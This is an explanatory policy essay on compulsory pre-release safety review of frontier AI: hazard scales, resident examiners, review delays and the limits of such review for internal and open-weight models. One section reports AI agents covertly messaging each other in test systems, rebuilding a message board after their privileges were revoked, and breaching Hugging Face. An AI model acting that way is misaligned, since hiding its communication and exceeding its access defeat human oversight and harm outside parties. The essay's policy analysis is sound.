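The comparison is weaker on measurement. Drug researchers can count how many patients recover with and without a drug, and nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves break. People in those fields broadly agree on what counts as a failure, but AI testers do not yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that even chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability lacks agreed evaluation methods. AI safeguards, unlike reactor valves, also have to withstand people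 who may spend 150 hours looking for a way to defeat them and then share it with everyone else.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation, research and accidents. It says there is little prospect of truly certifying a model as safe. That is a good reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, but it does not justify selling untested models. Regulators also cannot wait to learn from accidents, as they did with airplanes, if one accident could be an epidemic.

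### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, is meant to supply the missing measure. Federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would model the scale on the department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and apply it to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

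Federal examiners would also work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the developer builds them. Their job would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions.

Resident examiners could ease the time pressure of a 30-day review. At Juniper's developer, they would have known the safeguards for months and could have asked for changes before the formal tests began. But examiners who work near a company's engineers every day can become reluctant to upset them, so the government would have to rotate examiners or have outsiders check their conclusions.

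Six months looks optimistic for developing the scale itself. The Institute for Security and Technology expects it to take years to develop evaluation methods and the qualified people to use them. Biosafety levels are based on long experience with microbes and laboratory accidents, whereas the best public laboratory trial of AI models did not establish how much they helped novices. Checking the scale against real incidents is more feasible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In August, Sexton still considered a biological catastrophe caused by AI theoretical.

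The proposal also does not say how hard a safeguard must be to break at each level, and it does not explicitly let examiners hold back a commercial model. The agencies could set a minimum level of resources that breaking a safeguard must require, and raise it with the hazard, but only Congress could properly give examiners the power to hold back a model.

### Staff, delay and empty formality

The government has few people who could carry out a compulsory review. Sexton puts the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing center, at $15 million, though the Associated Press reports $10 million. He considers even $15 million too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million. That is 2 percent of the revenue of a company just large enough to face the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties, so the cost is hardly prohibitive. But even with more money, the government could not immediately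 find enough biologists with security clearances, and Gottheimer says private testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace a government review.

Congress could delay the release condition until the center can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if a law overrides state rules before the federal system is built, there may be a period with neither. The September letter asks Congress to let states keep stricter rules, which would avoid that gap.

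Delaying a model's release can also cause harm. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives people who protect computer systems a brief advantage, a "defender's window", and that they need advanced models quickly to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Patients may also have to wait longer for research that a model could speed up. If Juniper would save 60 lives a year, a 30-day review would mean about five fewer lives saved. The review is justified if it leads to limits that prevent about 98 deaths a year, but not if the model could not have helped an attacker anyway. A sensible law would therefore allow early release if the capability evaluation finds nothing dangerous.

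Reviews can also grow much longer than planned. As a warning, Sexton cites the Food and Drug Administration, which in 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. He proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and making decisions temporary and reversible. Early access would help against cyberattacks, because defenders could begin repairs during the review. It would help less against biological threats, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

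Some critics instead expect reviews to approve everything. Sexton thinks private verifiers could become "rubber stamps" because the companies they check would pay them. Government reviewers wouldn't depend on those companies for payment, but they may feel pressure to please the president.

Published standards would make both kinds of favoritism easier to notice. Under the June order, even the capability thresholds for review are classified, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). De Mooy points out that export rules have long had public thresholds, such as the key lengths of encryption products, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A regulator could do the same for AI by publishing how much effort an attack must take and keeping the test questions secret. If the public knew that the minimum was 100 hours, an official who approved a model that testers broke in ten would have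 to explain the decision.

### Models that never leave the company

A condition on release cannot prevent a model from causing harm before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another in the company's test systems since May 2026. On July 4, changes the agents had made caused an outage. OpenAI revoked their privileges, fixed the system and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message board, and they later attacked Hugging Face, with no customer involved at any point.

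The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face breach, might not have applied to it. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

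The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the government cannot know for certain what capabilities companies have created internally unless they have a duty to disclose them. The September letter also calls for examination before internal deployment, and resident examiners would see a model long before customers did. OpenAI says that it now requires a safety review before employees can use a model for practical work, and that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

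This objection is a good reason to add rules for internal use, but a weak reason to drop a release condition aimed at biological weapons. Such a condition is meant to stop novices, who cannot use a model that the company has not released. Employees and anyone who stole the weights could use it, but there are far fewer of them.

### Weaker, open and foreign models

Attackers can switch to whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. Each company's protection is now voluntary, so a condition that binds every developer would help. But Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the White House reviews would focus on top American products and exempt cheaper ones. That exemption would be risky if a cheap model could give the same dangerous help.

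A minimum difficulty of attack is of little use as a standard for open-weight models, so a release condition would have to judge them on capability alone. The UK AI Security Institute's report of December 2025 put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed models. If that gap still holds, people who cannot get dangerous help from today's best hosted model may be able to get it from a downloaded one next year.

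The lag limits how long a release condition can protect the public, but the condition is still useful. Six months is enough time to warn laboratories, improve the screening of DNA orders and start work on treatments. The condition would not be worthwhile only if the review took up most of that time, and a month-long review does not. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, the case for delaying hosted models would be much weaker, and the government would do better to spend its money on defenses outside AI companies.

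American law could require foreign developers to pass the same test before selling a hosted model in the United States, and Sexton's proposal covers any company that wants to release one there. But the law could not stop Moonshot from publishing model weights in China. President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and a rule that delayed only American companies would reduce their lead.

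The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the government to plan for international agreements, with ways to verify that other countries comply. Cantwell proposes common standards with allies and an emergency channel to China. The channel is much easier to negotiate, but it would mainly help after a dangerous model was in use. An agreement on testing before release would have to let each country check the other's models, and both would worry about revealing secrets.
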